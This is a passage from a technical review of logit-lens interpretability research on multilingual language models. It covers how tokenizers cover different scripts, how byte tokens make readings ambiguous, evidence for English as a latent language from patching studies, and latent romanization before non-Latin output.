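Gubler warns against comparing tokens per word across languages, because a word is not the same unit in every language. Amharic often uses one word where English uses several, so the table exaggerates its disadvantage. Comparing tokenizers on the same language is safer. In Hindi, where a character takes three bytes, Gemma 3 averages 9.3 bytes per token, or about three characters, while GPT-2 averages 1.7 bytes, which is only part of a character.

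Vocabulary coverage is improving in some newer models. Mehta and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B needs fewer tokens than Qwen3-30B-A3B for text in several languages, although languages in non-Latin scripts are still at a disadvantage.

### What a byte token can stand for

If a character has no token, the tokenizer spells it with byte tokens. The Chinese character 准, for example, has the number 51C6 in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number, or code point, to every character. The number is hexadecimal, and in binary it has sixteen digits. UTF-8 divides these into groups of four, six and six, and adds a fixed marker to each group:

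1110 **0101**, 10 **000111**, 10 **000110** = E5 87 86

The first byte therefore contains only the first four of the sixteen digits. A reader who sees the bytes one at a time can narrow down the character as follows:

| Bytes seen | Code points that fit | Number |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | U+5000 to U+5FFF | 4,096 |
| E5 87 | U+51C0 to U+51FF | 64 |
| E5 87 86 | U+51C6 (准) | 1 |

In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to models translating the French "préparation" into Chinese and found the token 0xE5 (0x marks a hexadecimal number). They identify it as the first byte of 准, which is reasonable because the expected answer was 准备. But 4,096 code points begin with this byte in UTF-8, including 冰 ("ice") and 吃 ("eat"). Some can be excluded if the tokenizer uses bytes only for characters without their own token,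 but many remain. An analyst who finds 0xE5 in the list of top tokens for a neuron's value vector has no prompt to narrow the choice.

The UTF-8 byte E0 can begin any character from U+0800 to U+0FFF, a range that includes Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Thai, Lao and Tibetan. If E0 tops a neuron's list, an analyst can't tell which of these scripts the neuron promotes. The two-byte tokens E0 A4 and E0 A5 occur only in Devanagari, but each can begin any of 64 code points. Bytes from the middle or end of a character, such as 87, can occur in almost any non-Latin script.

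Software can also make non-Latin tokens look Latin. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) found that the Arabic letter س appeared as "Ø³" in the output of Llama 3.2's tokenizer. The letter's two bytes, D8 and B3, stand for "Ø" and "³" in Latin-1, an older encoding. The paper attributes this to the tokenizer falling back on bytes. But the same characters can appear when a program prints a complete Arabic token without decoding it, and Llama 3 has thousands of complete Arabic tokens. Analysts should therefore decode the tokens before deciding which script a list favours.

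Even after decoding, many byte tokens don't belong to any one script, so sorting tokens by script misses them. *CHERRY* (2026) blocked all tokens in non-Latin scripts while a model answered a Korean prompt. The number of Korean characters fell from 46 to 9, and the model spelled those 9 with byte tokens that the filter let through.

### Devanagari in Llama-2 and Llama 3

*The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) uses the older Llama-2-13B to illustrate how a model writes the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, because Llama-2's tokenizer represents Devanagari characters as single tokens. Newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's split Devanagari into bytes, which fragments the logit lens output, according to the paper. A reader of Hindi can piece together a word from its letters but not from parts of letters.

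This contrast seems overstated, based on the counts by Meister and colleagues. The counts don't include Llama-2, but Phi-3-mini uses nearly the same tokenizer and has only 39 Devanagari tokens. Llama 3 has 113 Devanagari tokens that are one character long. Some may be duplicates that differ only in a preceding space, but even then they cover at least 57 characters. Llama 3 therefore has tokens for more Devanagari characters than Llama-2 does. It also has 845 longer Devanagari tokens.

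Fragments can still appear in Llama 3's output if a character has no token, or if the software prints tokens without decoding them. Describing the output as fragments is more accurate for Tamil and Bengali, because Llama 3 has almost no complete tokens for either script and encodes nearly every character as bytes.

Llama-2's output is easier to read than bytes, but it doesn't necessarily reveal more about meaning. When each letter is a token, the lens can show only the next letter of a word, which is about as informative as seeing "t" for "tea". Llama 3 has single tokens for some frequent Hindi words or parts of words, which are more informative.

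### Characters shared by Chinese and Japanese

Knowing the script doesn't always reveal the language. Unicode gives most characters shared by Chinese and Japanese a single code point, so a token such as 学生 ("student") is the same in both languages, and analyzing the token alone can't show which one the model is using.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) applies the logit lens to a model trained to reason in Japanese. Because the tokens didn't separate Japanese from Chinese, the measurements only distinguish English from non-English tokens. On inspection, the trained model's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while those of two related models included many Chinese ones. Jinnai treats this as an impression and doesn't claim that the model reasons internally in Japanese rather than Chinese.

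Characters shared by Japanese and Chinese also affect token counts. *NusaAksara* lists 4,070 Japanese tokens for Llama 3.1, compared with 812 for simplified Chinese and 495 for traditional Chinese. The Japanese figure probably includes many of the shared characters, so these counts don't show that Llama has three times as many tokens for Japanese as for Chinese.

One solution is to test only words that differ. Zhong and colleagues compiled 166 pairs of Chinese and Japanese words with the same meaning but different characters. But the difference may not appear in the first token. In their prompts, the Chinese and Japanese words for "music", 音乐 and 音楽, begin with the same character. If the tokenizer splits them into characters, the lens can't distinguish them until the second token. Zhong and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a word, which takes the second one into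 account.

Another solution is to count only characters unique to one language, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) does for closely related languages. For Japanese, these could be hiragana and katakana. But Japanese uses hiragana mostly for grammatical words and endings, and writes many nouns in characters it shares with Chinese. Counting hiragana tokens could therefore miss a neuron that promotes Japanese nouns.

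### How a script can lower a token's rank

Even if a script has good tokens for a concept, they may not reach the top of the list. To see why, write the unembedding row uₜ of a token as the average row S of its script plus a remainder rₜ. The token's score for a value vector v then has two parts:

uₜ · v = S · v + rₜ · v

The first part is the same for every token in the script, and the second is specific to each token. Adding one vector to all rows leaves the ranking unchanged, as an earlier section explained. But each script has its own average, so the first part can raise or lower all of one script's tokens relative to another's.

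Suppose a neuron's average score is +1 for Latin tokens and −1 for Devanagari tokens, and a token that matches the neuron's concept scores 1.5 above its script's average. In both scripts, the scores of unrelated tokens are normally distributed around the script's average with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Token | Script part | Concept part | Score | Standard deviations above its script's average |
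|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching English token | +1 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Matching Hindi token | −1 | +1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Average unrelated Latin token | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average unrelated Devanagari token | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The matching Hindi token scores one standard deviation below the Latin average, so about 84% of unrelated Latin tokens outrank it, or roughly 60,000 of Llama 3's 71,150 English tokens. Only about 96 English tokens outrank the matching English token. An analyst who reads the top few hundred tokens would find the English match and miss the Hindi one, although the neuron responds to the concept equally in both scripts.

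The Hindi token moves up only if the analyst subtracts the average row of each script separately. Subtracting the average row of the whole vocabulary doesn't help, because it lowers the scores of both matching tokens by the same amount.

### Do output matrices cluster by script?

The size of this effect depends on how far apart the scripts' average rows are in real models. The evidence on this is mostly indirect and differs between models.

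Some directions in the output matrix separate scripts. Miyashita found several Korean ones in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although undertrained tokens may explain them. Most of that model's other directions mixed tokens from unrelated languages and subjects, so the matrix isn't neatly divided by script.

*Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) found a large difference between the input embeddings of two older model families. In XLM-RoBERTa, a linear classifier could separate the embeddings of tokens in different writing systems with an average accuracy of 99.2%. In mT5, the fifty nearest neighbours of a token came from 7.61 writing systems on average and were often translations of it. XLM-RoBERTa's input and output embeddings are tied, so its result also applies to its output matrix. mT5's are untied, so its output matrix might look different.

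A model's states also contain information about script. Gurgurov and colleagues calculated the difference between the average states for Latin and non-Latin versions of the same Hindi and Arabic sentences. Adding this difference to a model's states usually made the model write in Latin script, even for languages with other scripts such as Russian, Greek and Thai. One direction can therefore favour Latin tokens as a group. However, they added the difference at every layer, so the later layers may have produced part of the effect, and the experiment doesn't show how far apart the rows of the output matrix are.

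*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognize a text's language from a model's states, then compared the direction for each language with the rows of the output matrix. The alignment was very low for Spanish, French and German, and the paper concludes that models don't separate languages by script alone. The low alignment may also be partly due to the measure, which defines a token's language by its Unicode characters and so can't distinguish a Spanish token from a French one.

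Short output rows can also put a script at a disadvantage. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) found that Latin, Chinese and Japanese tokens were heavily overrepresented among the 5% of tokens with the longest output rows, while tokens of languages with little training data were rare there. In a real model, a matching concept that adds 1.5 to an English token's score may therefore add less to a Hindi token's.

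### Ranking within a script

An analyst can remove the script's contribution by ranking the tokens of each script separately. In the example, the matching Hindi token scores three standard deviations above the Devanagari average. Only about one unrelated token among Llama 3's 958 Devanagari tokens should score higher, so the match would be near the top of the Devanagari list instead of about 60,000 places down the full list.

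For comparing scripts, a token's number of standard deviations above its script's average is more useful than its rank. If the Devanagari remainders were half as long, the matching token would gain only 0.75, but the spread of the unrelated tokens would also shrink, from 0.5 to 0.25. The match would still be three standard deviations above the average. A high rank is also weaker evidence in a short list. A token picked at random has a 15% chance of being among the top ten of Qwen's 67 Devanagari tokens, but only a 0.07% chance of being among the top ten of Gemma's 13,684.

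When researchers apply the logit lens to hidden states, they sometimes group tokens by script, but they usually add up the tokens' probabilities instead of ranking them. *Language Defaults Before Content* measured each script's total probability during translation from English. In translation into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had 5% to 10% of the probability up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. In translation into Norwegian Nynorsk, Latin tokens had about 50% up to layer 15 and 94% at layer 19.

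These sums depend on how many tokens each script has. If a model spread its probability evenly over Llama 3.1's vocabulary, Latin tokens would get 76% and Cyrillic tokens 5%. The high Latin share in the early layers of such an experiment may therefore partly reflect the large number of Latin tokens in the vocabulary.

Gurgurov and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring changes. For each script, they exponentiate the logits of its tokens and add them up, then compare the logarithms of the two sums:

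margin = log Σ exp(logits of native-script tokens) − log Σ exp(logits of Latin tokens)

If all tokens had the same logit, the margin for 958 Devanagari and 71,150 Latin tokens would be about −4.3 because there are more Latin tokens. The team cancels this constant by measuring how much the margin changes when they patch part of the model.

None of these studies ranks a neuron's tokens within each script, so how much this would improve readings of neurons is untested. Such a ranking can't make up for missing tokens. Qwen's Devanagari list will always have a token at the top, but only one token in the list is longer than a single character. Undertrained tokens are also a bigger problem in a short list, because a few of them can fill the top places.

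Ranking within a script also hides the neuron's effect on one script relative to another. In the example, the neuron raises Latin tokens by 2 more than Devanagari tokens on average, which affects what the model writes. Analysts should ignore this difference when identifying which concept the neuron promotes, but report it when explaining why the model answers in English.

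## Whether English tokens in middle layers mean an English representation

When a model translates a French word into Chinese, the logit lens often shows the English word in the middle layers. Researchers call the language of such intermediate tokens the model's latent language, and some conclude that the model thinks in English. The inference has three steps:

1. In the middle layers, the lens gives English tokens the highest scores.
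2. The lens reads the representation, so the language of the top tokens is the language of the representation.
3. The representation is therefore English.

The first step is an observation that holds for many models. Most of the disagreement concerns the second step, which is an assumption about the lens. Because lens readings can be unreliable in early layers, Gurgurov and colleagues use only the last ten layers. They treat the readings as evidence of what one can decode from a state, which may differ from how the model uses that state.

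### Three explanations for the same reading

Different representations can produce the same top token. Suppose states have two coordinates, the first for language (negative for English, positive for Chinese) and the second for the concept of a flower. The output rows are (−1, 2) for "flower", (2, 1) for the Chinese character 花 ("flower"), and (2, 0) for a byte token that begins 花.

| Representation | State | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 | Score of the byte token |
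|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (−1, 3) | 7 | 1 | −2 |
| Neutral between languages | (0, 3) | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Chinese | (1.5, 3) | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |

The English state and the neutral state both rank "flower" first. The Chinese state does too if the vocabulary has no token for 花, because the only alternative to "flower" is then the byte token.

Many models are trained mostly on English text, which is one reason to expect an English representation. Translating a prompt into English first can also improve a model's answers in other languages, so a model would benefit from learning to do this internally. English tokens appear in middle layers even when neither the input nor the output is English, and vectors computed from English text are particularly good at changing what a model writes in other languages.

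A representation shared across languages would be efficient because the model could learn a fact once and use it in every language. Such a representation could still lie closer to English tokens, since training mostly requires the model to turn concepts into English words. Vocabulary projection would then return English tokens for a state that isn't specific to any language. If this is right, researchers should be able to change the concept in a state without changing the output language, and to swap states from different languages.

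A third explanation is that more English words than Hindi words have their own tokens, so the lens might show English even if the model represented the concept in Hindi. If so, English should lose its lead when as many of the other language's words have their own tokens.

### English before Chinese in Llama-2

Most later work builds on a study by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024). *Do Llamas Work in English?* tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence.

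Many tokens belong to several languages. "An", for example, is common in English, French and German. To avoid this ambiguity, Wendler and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and have a single-token English translation. They found 139 for the repetition and gap-filling tasks. They then translated the words into French, German and Russian and removed those that began with the same token as the English word, such as "photographier" for "photograph". *LinguaMap* (2026) instead joins ambiguous tokens into whole words before identifying the language.

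In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. For translation into Chinese with the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues describe three phases:

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
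| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how evenly the lens spreads probability over tokens. Its maximum for Llama-2's 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, so the early readings are close to uniform. Token energy, E, measures how closely a state h lines up with the output rows u:

E² = (average of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens)

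A typical output row has an energy of 100%. An energy of 20% means that much of the state points in directions that have little effect on the current logits, though later layers may use them. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the middle layers work with concepts biased towards English, so English is a pivot more in meaning than in wording. The low energy is weaker support for this than it may seem, because even the final states reach only about 30%.

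Every Chinese word had its own token and English still scored higher, so the vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain the result. The scoring did favor English somewhat, because the team counted every token that could begin the English word, such as "f", "fl" and "flow", but for Chinese only the character itself and its first byte. This probably matters little, since the paper's example shows the full word "flower" at the top. The unembedding rows for English tokens might also be longer, or closer on average to the model's hidden states, and choosing single-token words doesn't correct for either.

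Chinese was an exception in the repetition task, where it rose alongside English or faster. Wendler and colleagues suggest that having its own tokens helped, since all the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. Their Estonian results count against this explanation, because only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when the model only had to copy a word.

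### English words in open-ended text

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for an English representation in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four larger models write 720 sentences each and used GPT-4o to judge whether an English equivalent of each word appeared among the lens's top tokens at any layer. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but grammatical words such as "du" had no English counterpart. Across the sentences, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya-23-35B.

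The paper also reports how many tokens each model needs for a set of Mandarin words, which makes it possible to check the vocabulary explanation:

| Model | Single-token Mandarin words (of 64) | Average tokens per word | Generated Mandarin words with an English match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 50 | 1.41 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0 | 3.52 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35 | 1.80 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 47 | 1.47 | 41% |

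Training data seems to affect the share of English matches more than missing Mandarin tokens do. Mixtral's vocabulary covers much less Mandarin than Gemma's, but the two models have almost the same share. Gemma and Aya have similar Mandarin coverage but very different shares, and Aya's training covered 23 languages while Gemma's focused on English. This comparison includes only four models, which differ in many ways. Some of the matches are also coincidences, since each word had a chance to match at every layer.

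Schut and colleagues then tested whether vectors made from English sentences can control what the models write in other languages. A vector for the topic "love", for example, is the average state for sentences about love minus the average state for sentences about hate. During generation, the team added a topic vector and a vector for the output language. They counted a success if the text contained the target word and stayed coherent. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from sentences in the output language.

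This is causal evidence, which the lens can't provide. Schut and colleagues argue that if the representation were equally shared, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. But English vectors might work better simply because they contain less noise. The models were trained on more English, and their tokenizers split English words into fewer tokens, so averages over English sentences may capture a topic more accurately. Vectors for the same topic in different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which suggests that most of the representation is shared and a smaller part is specific to each language.

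### Models with less English training

If the latent language depends on training, it should change in models that learned from more text in other languages. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models with 13 billion parameters on Japanese tasks:

| Model | Training data | Vocabulary | Latent language for Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | 32,000 | English |
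| Swallow | Llama-2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | 43,176 | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | half English, half Japanese | 96,867 | mostly Japanese |

The models differ in both vocabulary and training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces makes this worse, because it probably puts Japanese words at a disadvantage in Llama-2, which has the smallest vocabulary.

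In a follow-up, Zhong and colleagues found similar patterns in models specialized in Chinese, and also tested French and Arabic ones. When a newer version of LLM-jp translated French into Chinese, its middle layers favoured the Japanese word. Middle layers can therefore favour a language other than English that is neither the input nor the output language.

The latent language may also affect the content of an answer. Zhong and colleagues asked the models, in Japanese, what the official language of "our country" is. Llama-2 showed English in the middle layers and gave "English" as its final answer, while both Japanese-trained models answered "Japanese". This is consistent with English representations favoring answers about English-speaking countries, but the Japanese-trained models were also trained on far more text about Japan. The full test had only 49 questions.

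*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* reports more mixed results for Aya-23-8B, a model with balanced multilingual training. It compares Aya with Llama-3.1-8B and a Chinese version of Llama-2 on 54 translation tasks. In translation from English to Chinese, Llama-3.1 showed mainly English until the final layers, and the Chinese model showed Chinese through most layers. Aya showed several languages between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, though English still led. That lead may partly reflect the English input, and some of the Japanese may come from characters it shares with Chinese.

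English has a smaller share when a study covers more languages. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, tested word translation from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages and looked in the middle layers for the correct answer in any of those languages. English accounted for 48.5% of the correct intermediate answers in Llama-3.1-8B and 30.7% in Aya-23-8B. Most of the rest were in widely used languages.

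Even these shares may be too high for English, partly because all the instructions were in English. The team also read multi-token words by adding the model's final output to the prompt one token at a time. If that output was in Marathi, a middle layer that favoured a three-token Hindi word had to continue that word after a Marathi token. Single-token words avoid this problem, and English has more of them.

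Bafna and colleagues use the intermediate answers to explain why models write poorly in less common languages. They hypothesize that a model often finds the right concept but fails to translate it into the output language. Suppose a model translates 30 of 100 words correctly, and for 75 words, including those 30, some middle layer shows a correct answer in some language. Translation failure then accounts for 45 of the 70 errors, or 64%. In the experiment, translation failure accounted for more than half of the errors in 78% of language pairs for Llama and 65% for Aya. The measure favors the middle layers because it accepts a correct answer from any of several layers and in many languages, but checks only one final answer. It also relies on the lens, so it doesn't show that the model would have used the intermediate answer.

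Middle-layer readings don't always predict the output language. Jinnai applied the lens at the start of reasoning in Swallow and in CAT-Thinking, a model trained to reason in Japanese. The two models' curves were similar until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking towards non-English ones.

### Other ways to read the same states

The choice of method can change which latent language a model appears to use. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared three methods on the same states from models answering exam questions in many languages: the plain logit lens, the tuned lens and a method that doesn't use the vocabulary. The third fits one cluster per language to the states the model produces for texts in that language, then checks which cluster a new state fits best.

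The plain lens gave English the highest share. In Llama-3.1, for example, it still showed a lot of English 50% to 75% of the way through the layers, while the cluster method already favoured the language of the question. In the more multilingual Apertus models, both methods gave English a low share in the late layers.

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things. This undermines the second step of the inference, because the "language of the representation" depends on the method used. But it doesn't show that the plain lens is wrong. The cluster method is trained on states labelled by the language of the text, so it may only be detecting the input language. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, which could hide an English stage, so Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it.

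### Separating a concept from its language

Activation patching measures the model's output, so it doesn't require choosing a lens. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B two prompts that differed in concept and output language. One asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

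| Layer of the patch | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| about 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the patch changed the output language but not the concept. The state at the last token therefore contains the output language at an earlier layer than the concept, and the two are at least partly separate.

The team tested whether the model represents concept and language independently, or ties every concept to a language and solves a different translation problem for each language pair. They averaged the states for the same concept across several input languages and inserted the average into a new translation prompt. If each state were tied to its language, the average should be an incoherent mixture, but it improved the translations. The results were similar for six other models, including Aya-23-8B and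 Gemma 2 2B. A model could also write a definition from an averaged state.

The result from Dumas and colleagues is good evidence against separate concepts for each language, but it doesn't rule out English as a pivot. If the model first turned every input word into an English representation, the states from different languages would also be similar, and averaging them would work too.

### The English default in Gemma 3

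*Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026), by Qian and Scherrer, separates language from content in whole sentences. For each sentence, Qian and Scherrer chose one translation direction the model handled well and one it handled badly, such as Hindi to English and Kashmiri to Chinese. They then copied the state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing one. They patched one layer at a time, and only for the first generated token. The main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers.

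A successful patch could transfer the content of the sentence, the output language or both. The authors therefore compared four kinds of donor state:

- The **matched** donor comes from the same sentence.
- The **shuffled** donor comes from a different sentence.
- The **mean** donor is the average over all the successful prompts.
- The **mean difference** is the average for the successful prompts minus the average for the failing ones, which the authors add to the existing state instead of replacing it.

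Only the matched donor contains the content of the sentence. The table shows how much closer the output moved to the correct English translation in the six pairs where the successful direction was into English and the failing one into another language. The measure is chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in short sequences of characters and words.

| Donor | Gain at layer 15 | Gain at layer 16 |
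|---|---|---|
| Matched | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Shuffled | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Mean difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

All four donors switched the output to English at about the same layer, so the switch doesn't depend on content. A donor from the wrong sentence works because the right sentence is still available to the model at other positions in the prompt. Adding the mean difference also works, so a single direction is enough to cause the switch.

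Content appears one layer later, at layer 17. In seven pairs, the output language was the same in both directions, so the patch couldn't change it and any gain had to come from content. At layer 17, the matched donor improved the translation by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor made it worse by 2.35. The effect was clearer on four-option reading-comprehension questions, where accuracy with the matched donor rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. The shuffled and mean donors stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.

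Most other target languages take effect only at layers 22 to 24, and less reliably. Patching switched 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, but only 12% from Norwegian Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian. The same order appeared in two other models:

| Model | Layers | English switch | Content | Closely related target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
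| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch built up over several layers, and the matched donor already had a small advantage at layer 13, so the first two stages are less distinct.

Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as an English default. The patching result alone doesn't establish this, because the donor prompts for these pairs specified English as the target language. The case for a default depends on the contrast with target languages that take effect later, and on lens readings from prompts that didn't specify English. The early group also includes other widely used Latin-script languages, so the signal may not be specific to English. This could explain why Italian took effect before the concept in the experiment by Dumas and colleagues. The late results for other languages are also uncertain, because later layers may read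 the target language from the prompt again and override an early patch.

In Gemma, the ordinary donors used for comparison switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English at the layer of the switch, but adding or removing sparse autoencoder features that seemed related to the languages left English at 0% to 5%. For Nynorsk and Swedish, by contrast, fifty features captured more than 90% of the direction that separates the two languages, yet changing the selected features didn't switch the output. An analyst who searched only for readable language features would therefore have missed the English signal, which had the larger effect.

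The effects of removing sentence-specific features support the order of the first two stages. Removing them from the donor state improved the result by 4.6 points at layer 16, as one would expect if only the language mattered, but reduced it by 3.6 points at layer 17 and by 18.5 points at layer 28.

This order fits a shared representation with an English language setting better than a full translation into English, because one direction changes the language without any content, and content arrives separately. However, the content that appears at layer 17 could be closer to English than to other languages, and the experiments don't test this.

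### Where the lens and patching agree

Qian and Scherrer also applied the logit lens to unpatched prompts. For translation from English into Nynorsk, they added up the probabilities of all Latin-script tokens and, separately, those of English function words such as "the".

| Layer | Latin-script tokens | English function words |
|---|---|---|
| up to 15 | about 0.50 | – |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.012 |
| 17 | 0.81 | – |
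| 19 | 0.94 | – |
| 22 | – | 0.47 (peak) |
| 33 | – | 0.03 |

The lens and patching show the same broad order. Latin tokens start to rise at layer 16, where patching first switches the output to English. Cyrillic and Chinese characters, and letters that distinguish closely related languages, rise only around layer 24, where patching begins to affect those languages. The function words also support the idea that English is a default, because the model still favoured English for several layers when the prompt asked for Nynorsk. This may be partly because English was the source language.

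Patching and vocabulary projection disagree about when English appears. A patch at layer 16 is enough to make the model write in English, but English function words have a probability of only 1.2% at that layer and don't peak until six layers later. Some of this delay may come from the comparison itself, because the donor states came from prompts that asked for English, while these readings came from prompts that asked for Nynorsk, and function words are only a small part of English. Still, a state may contain a strong signal for English before English words reach the top of the list. Dating the switch by the peak in English words would place it after the content, whereas patching places it before.

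The value of 0.50 before the switch doesn't show that the model leans towards Latin script, because an even spread of probability over the vocabulary would give Latin tokens slightly more than half. Meister and colleagues classify 53% of Gemma 3's tokens as English, even without accented and single letters. Wendler and colleagues found nearly uniform distributions in the early layers of Llama-2, and the same may be true here, although other distributions could also add up to 0.50.

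Against this baseline, the 0.56 at layer 16 is barely a preference for Latin script, and the 0.81 at layer 17 is the first clear one. A value of 0.75 would be a strong preference for Latin script in Gemma 3 but no preference in Llama 3.1, where an even spread already gives Latin tokens about that share.

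## Romanized spellings before non-Latin output

Shortly before a model writes a word in a non-Latin script, the logit lens sometimes shows parts of that word in Latin letters. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) named this latent romanization. It differs from latent English because the Latin letters spell the target word instead of translating it.

English and romanized tokens both appear when Llama-2-13B translates the French word for "door" into Arabic. The answer is باب, pronounced "bab". For most of the upper half of the layers, the lens shows "door" and "gates". A few layers before the end, it shows "Bab" and, after the first Arabic letter, "ab". Arabic letters replace these only in the last layers. The English tokens suggest that the state contains the word's meaning, and the romanized ones suggest that it also contains something about the word's form, such as its letters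 or sounds.

### "Darwaza" in Llama-2

The main example in RomanLens is Llama-2-7B translating the French "porte" (door) into Hindi. The answer is दरवाज़ा, or "darwaza" in Latin letters. Llama-2 writes Devanagari almost letter by letter, so the lens gives a separate reading before each letter. Between layers 20 and 29, these readings intermittently include "w", "aza", "azz", "j" and "a". The Devanagari letters then replace them.

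The piece "aza" covers three sounds, but the next Devanagari token covers only one letter, so the state at that step seems to contain more of the word than the model is about to write. An analyst who found "aza" at the top of a late neuron's list would probably not connect it with Hindi, let alone with doors. But RomanLens reads hidden states, so it doesn't show whether value vectors also produce such pieces.

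### Counting romanized tokens

Saji and colleagues counted romanized tokens in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam, Georgian and Chinese. They also inspected single examples in Greek, Ukrainian, Amharic, Hebrew and Arabic. The models were Gemma-2-9B (with and without instruction tuning), Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. Each model had to translate a word, repeat a word or fill a gap in a sentence.

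The team used software to convert each target word into Latin letters. At every step of writing the word, they checked whether the lens gave any matching Latin token a probability above 0.1. They looked only at the last ten layers, where their charts showed readable Latin pieces, and they avoided the tuned lens because its training might hide a romanized stage. What counted as a match depended on the step:

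| Step | Pieces that match | Examples for "darwaza" | Single letters that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Beginnings of the word | d, dar, darwa | d |
| Middle tokens | Any part of the word | w, rwa, aza | a, d, r, w, z |
| Last token | Endings of the word | a, za, waza | a |

Under these rules, "azz" and "j" don't match "darwaza", although a reader of the chart would probably accept them.

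The latent fraction of a layer is the share of each word's steps that have a match, averaged over all words. If a model writes one word in five tokens with one match and another in four tokens with none, the latent fraction is (0.2 + 0) / 2 = 0.1.

To avoid counting English pieces as romanized ones, the team dropped every word whose romanized pieces overlapped with pieces of its English translation. For example, they dropped "rope" because the Hindi word, "rassi", also begins with "r".

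Romanized tokens appeared in every language except Chinese, mostly in the last six or seven layers. When Gemma-2-9B translated from English, the latent fraction in most languages stayed below about 0.01 for the first token of a word and reached up to about 0.2 for the last. So even at the peak, most words showed no romanized token at any given layer. The paper's abstract says intermediate layers "frequently" represent words in romanized form, but the word it uses elsewhere, "occasionally", fits these numbers better.

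Saji and colleagues suggest that the last token of a word is easier to predict, so the model determines it earlier, leaving a few layers before those that produce the native script. The repetition task also produced more romanized tokens than the other two tasks, perhaps because repetition is easier.

They attribute the Chinese exception to the script, whose characters don't spell out sounds, and to the large amount of Chinese training data. The tokenizer could also explain it. Most of the Mandarin words that Schut and colleagues checked were single tokens in Gemma-2-27B, which has the same vocabulary as the 9B model. A single-token word has only a first step, and romanized tokens were rare at the first step in every language. The method also works poorly for models that split characters into bytes, because a byte doesn't identify a letter.

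### Matches by chance

Matching any part of a word can produce false positives. "Darwaza" has 26 different substrings, and five of them are single letters. If the lens showed a random letter from ordinary English text at a middle step, it would match one of those five about 21% of the time. At the first step only "d" would match (about 4%), and at the last step only "a" (about 8%). A longer piece such as "aza" is much better evidence than "a", but both count equally toward the latent fraction.

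One could measure the false-positive rate by matching the same lens readings against the romanized spelling of a different word from the same language, of about the same length. If 20% of steps matched the correct word and 15% matched the wrong one, only 5 percentage points would be specific to the correct word.

Saji and colleagues don't report such a control. They chose the threshold of 0.1 over 0.05 and 0.01 because it gave the best balance between true and false positives, but they don't give a false-positive rate.

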